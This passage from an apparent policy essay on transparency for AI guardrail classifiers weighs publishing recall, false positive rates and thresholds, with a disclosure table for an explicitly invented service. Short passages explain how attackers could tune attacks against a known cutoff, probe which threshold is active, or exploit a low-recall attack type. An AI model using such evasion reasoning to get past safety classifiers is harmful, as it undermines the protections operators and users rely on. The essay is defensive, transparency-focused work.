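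In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy calls the accuracy information published so far "essentially meaningless". He gives the example of Meta, whose actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in one quarter in late 2024, to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. This suggests Meta was wrongly removing more posts, but nobody outside the company can calculate its precision from these counts, because many people with a good case never appeal.

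Recall is hard to report when attacks are rare. The invented service would need about a million labels to count missed attacks by random sampling, about as many as it would need to estimate the base rate. In a simulation, Wei and colleagues reduced the labelling by up to half by sorting comments into bands by a classifier's score and sampling each band separately. However, missed comments made up 4.1% of what the filter passed in their study, a far higher share than the invented service's missed attacks. An operator with rare attacks will probably have to rely on recall from a test set and state this in its report.

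### Reasons for withholding

Developers who don't want to publish thresholds have four main arguments: attackers could use the information, thresholds change too often, published figures encourage gaming, and admitting errors creates legal risk. These arguments don't apply equally to the raw cutoff, such as 0.9, and to the recall and FPR it produces. The cutoff means little outside the system, as Shire and Kim's five versions of one detector showed. A developer can keep it secret with almost no loss to readers, who need the recall and the FPR.

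Anthropic says it removed parts of its public Frontier Safety Roadmap partly to avoid telling "threat actors" too much about its current protections. The same concern applies to a classifier's cutoff, but only if attackers can calculate scores themselves, as they can when an operator uses a freely available classifier. They could then rewrite an attack on their own computers until it scored below the cutoff, so the operator has good reason to keep the number secret. The FPR is of little use to anyone trying to get past the classifier.

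Overall recall is more useful to attackers, but they can often work it out quickly. Suppose someone sends the invented service two independent, typical attacks. Both get through 90% of the time at the strict threshold and 1% of the time at the loose one, so two attempts are usually enough to tell which threshold is in use. Withholding recall therefore gives almost no protection if attackers can see which requests the service blocks. It gives more if the flags are silent, as with Anthropic's self-assessment monitor.

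Recall by attack type is the riskiest figure to publish. If a developer publishes a table showing that one named method gets past the classifier 99% of the time, attackers will use that method. The developer can instead publish the lowest recall without naming the method. When a test reveals a severe weakness, it also seems reasonable for the developer to delay publication briefly to fix it.

Thresholds change often, and operating points can change even when the threshold doesn't, as they did after some of the model updates that Shire and Kim tested. This is a reason to date the figures and to publish the rule for choosing the threshold, since the rule can stay the same when the threshold changes. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a new model card with each release. Their toxicity example covers two versions of one classifier, and the first version did poorly on comments containing words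 such as "gay" and "lesbian". The EU templates require companies to explain substantive changes that affect the figures, and allow them to publish corrected versions. A service that resets its threshold every week could report the highest FPR and the lowest recall of the period.

Gaming is harder to prevent. Agarwal and colleagues describe how a platform can look better without making better decisions, by setting itself an easy target, changing which content the target covers, or granting fewer appeals. Guardrail developers have similar options. A developer who had to publish only the FPR could raise the threshold, perhaps to the invented service's strict threshold. One who had to publish only recall could lower the threshold until the classifier flagged nearly everything. Publishing both for the same threshold prevents these two tricks, but the developer can still choose an easy test.

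Withholding the figures from the public wouldn't end the gaming, because companies also set goals internally. Agarwal and colleagues propose that any target a company publishes be the one it uses internally, and that the company explain any change to it. Companies often seem to have internal figures already, judging by Davy's account of Meta. In 2019, experts Meta had commissioned asked it to publish precision and recall. Meta was already using these measures internally, but it replied that ambiguous cases would complicate them. More than six years later, it still hadn't published them.

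The argument about legal risk accurately describes the developer's interests. Rodriguez and colleagues identify fear of criticism, or even liability, as a major obstacle to publishing the performance of child-safety classifiers. They reply that hiding errors doesn't eliminate them, and that published results help other organizations decide where to set thresholds and when to involve human reviewers. A developer can also reduce the risk by publishing what it measured without promising to maintain it, since, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, a measured result isn't a target that the company can miss.

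Secrecy protects the developer but puts other people at risk if customers rely on a guardrail that misses 95% of attacks. McCaslin and colleagues recall that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years, exposing many patients to a serious risk of heart problems. But a developer that discloses alone is at a disadvantage. OpenAI's classifier for images of child abuse now has a known racial gap in recall, while competitors with unpublished results may have larger gaps. Requiring all developers to disclose would remove that disadvantage, which voluntary cards can't do.

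### Auditors and ranges

A developer can show sensitive details to an independent auditor instead of publishing them. McCaslin and colleagues allow this if the developer's report includes a statement from the auditor confirming that they have seen the information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for information that could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The company gives outside evaluators extensive access, and the evaluators publish evidence and conclusions.

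Readers then need to know how independent the auditor was. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) set a good example in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They state that they relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and that the company had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. They add that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that they made minor changes after its feedback but changed none of their conclusions.

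Cotra (2026) criticizes confidential review in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgment. She is writing about the risk that humans lose control of AI, which she says has no settled measurement methods. Recall and the FPR, by contrast, have exact definitions, so an auditor can confirm a number as well as give an opinion. Customers need the number because they can't calculate precision from a verdict such as "adequate".

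The Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to undergo independent audits. Zornetta (2026) considers this one of the Act's most significant innovations, because outsiders have long been unable to verify what platforms report. Outsiders can also look for contradictions between a company's own documents, as *From Reports to Reality* (2025) does for Instagram, treating inconsistencies as possible signs of misreporting. Customers with access to a guardrail can test it themselves, for example with OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool*, which calculates precision, recall and AUROC from a file of labelled examples.

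Another compromise is to publish a range for recall. Suppose the invented service stated an FPR of 0.001% and a recall of "below 10%". A customer who knew the base rate could work out that the service catches fewer than 100 of its 1,000 daily attacks and that at least half of its flags are false. At the loose threshold, with an FPR of 1% and a recall of "80% to 95%", precision would be between 0.8% and 0.9%. In both cases the range gives customers most of what they need. The FPR should be exact, or nearly so, because precision depends heavily on it and attackers gain little from knowing it.

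### A disclosure for the invented service

The table below shows what a report could disclose about the strict threshold. The dates and test details are invented, and the ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. The last column names a norm that calls for the item, at least in general terms. "Inferred" marks items that go beyond those norms but follow from the arithmetic of rare attacks.

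| Item | Disclosure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Block the request, then have a person review it | European Commission |
| Unit | One request, scored without earlier messages | Inferred |
| Threshold rule | Lowest cutoff that kept confirmed false alarms to 100 a day in September 2026 | Mitchell and colleagues |
| Date set | October 1, 2026, before the tests below | Inferred, from the similar rule of McCaslin and colleagues |
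| Raw cutoff | Withheld, but confirmed by an auditor | Inferred, from the same source |
| FPR, ordinary traffic | 0.0010% (0.0008–0.0012%), or 100 of 9,999,000 requests on November 2 | Mitchell and colleagues |
| FPR, hard-benign requests | 0.6% (0.3–1.1%), or 12 of 2,000 | Mitchell and colleagues |
| Recall, all test attacks | 5.0% (3.7–6.5%), or 50 of 1,000 | European Commission |
| Recall, familiar jailbreak templates | 5.4% (4.1–7.1%), or 49 of 900 | Mitchell and colleagues |
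| Recall, worst attack type | 1.0% (0.0–5.4%), or 1 of 100; only the auditor knows the type | Mitchell and colleagues; leaving out the name is inferred |
| Source of labels | Two people per item, using a written policy and without seeing the score | European Commission |
| Estimated base rate | 1 in 10,000 requests (0.8–1.2), from an audit in October | European Commission, as a share of views |
| Expected flags | 150 a day, of which 50 are attacks | Inferred |
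| Precision | 33% (26–41%) | European Commission |
| Expected misses | 950 attacks a day | Inferred |
| Review budget | 2.5 hours a day | Inferred |
| Implied cost ratio | One miss counts as 2 to 118 false alarms | Inferred |

None of the norms includes the expected number of misses, which is probably the most useful figure for a customer. The developer can calculate it from the recall and the base rate, but many readers wouldn't think to do so.

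The cost ratio also lets customers object to how a developer weighed the two kinds of error. Mitchell and colleagues ask developers which errors they gave priority, and a developer could answer that it wanted to avoid inconveniencing users. The ratio shows how many wrongly blocked requests the developer considered as bad as one successful attack. A customer that puts that number at 1,000 can see that the strict threshold is wrong for its purposes.

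Readers can also check some figures against each other. Reviewers confirm about 50 attacks a day. If those are 5% of the total, there are about 1,000 attacks a day, which matches the audit. If the audit had found 3,000, the classifier would be catching only about 1.7% of real attacks, which would mean the test attacks were easier to detect than real ones.

The FPR on hard-benign requests can also show whether the ordinary FPR applies to a particular customer. At 0.6%, 16,700 hard-benign requests a day would produce all 100 false alarms, so such requests can make up at most about one in 600 of the total. But if a computer security firm sent 10,000 requests a day and all of them resembled the hard-benign test, the service would block about 60 of them. The firm would have expected one wrongful block every ten days based on the ordinary FPR.
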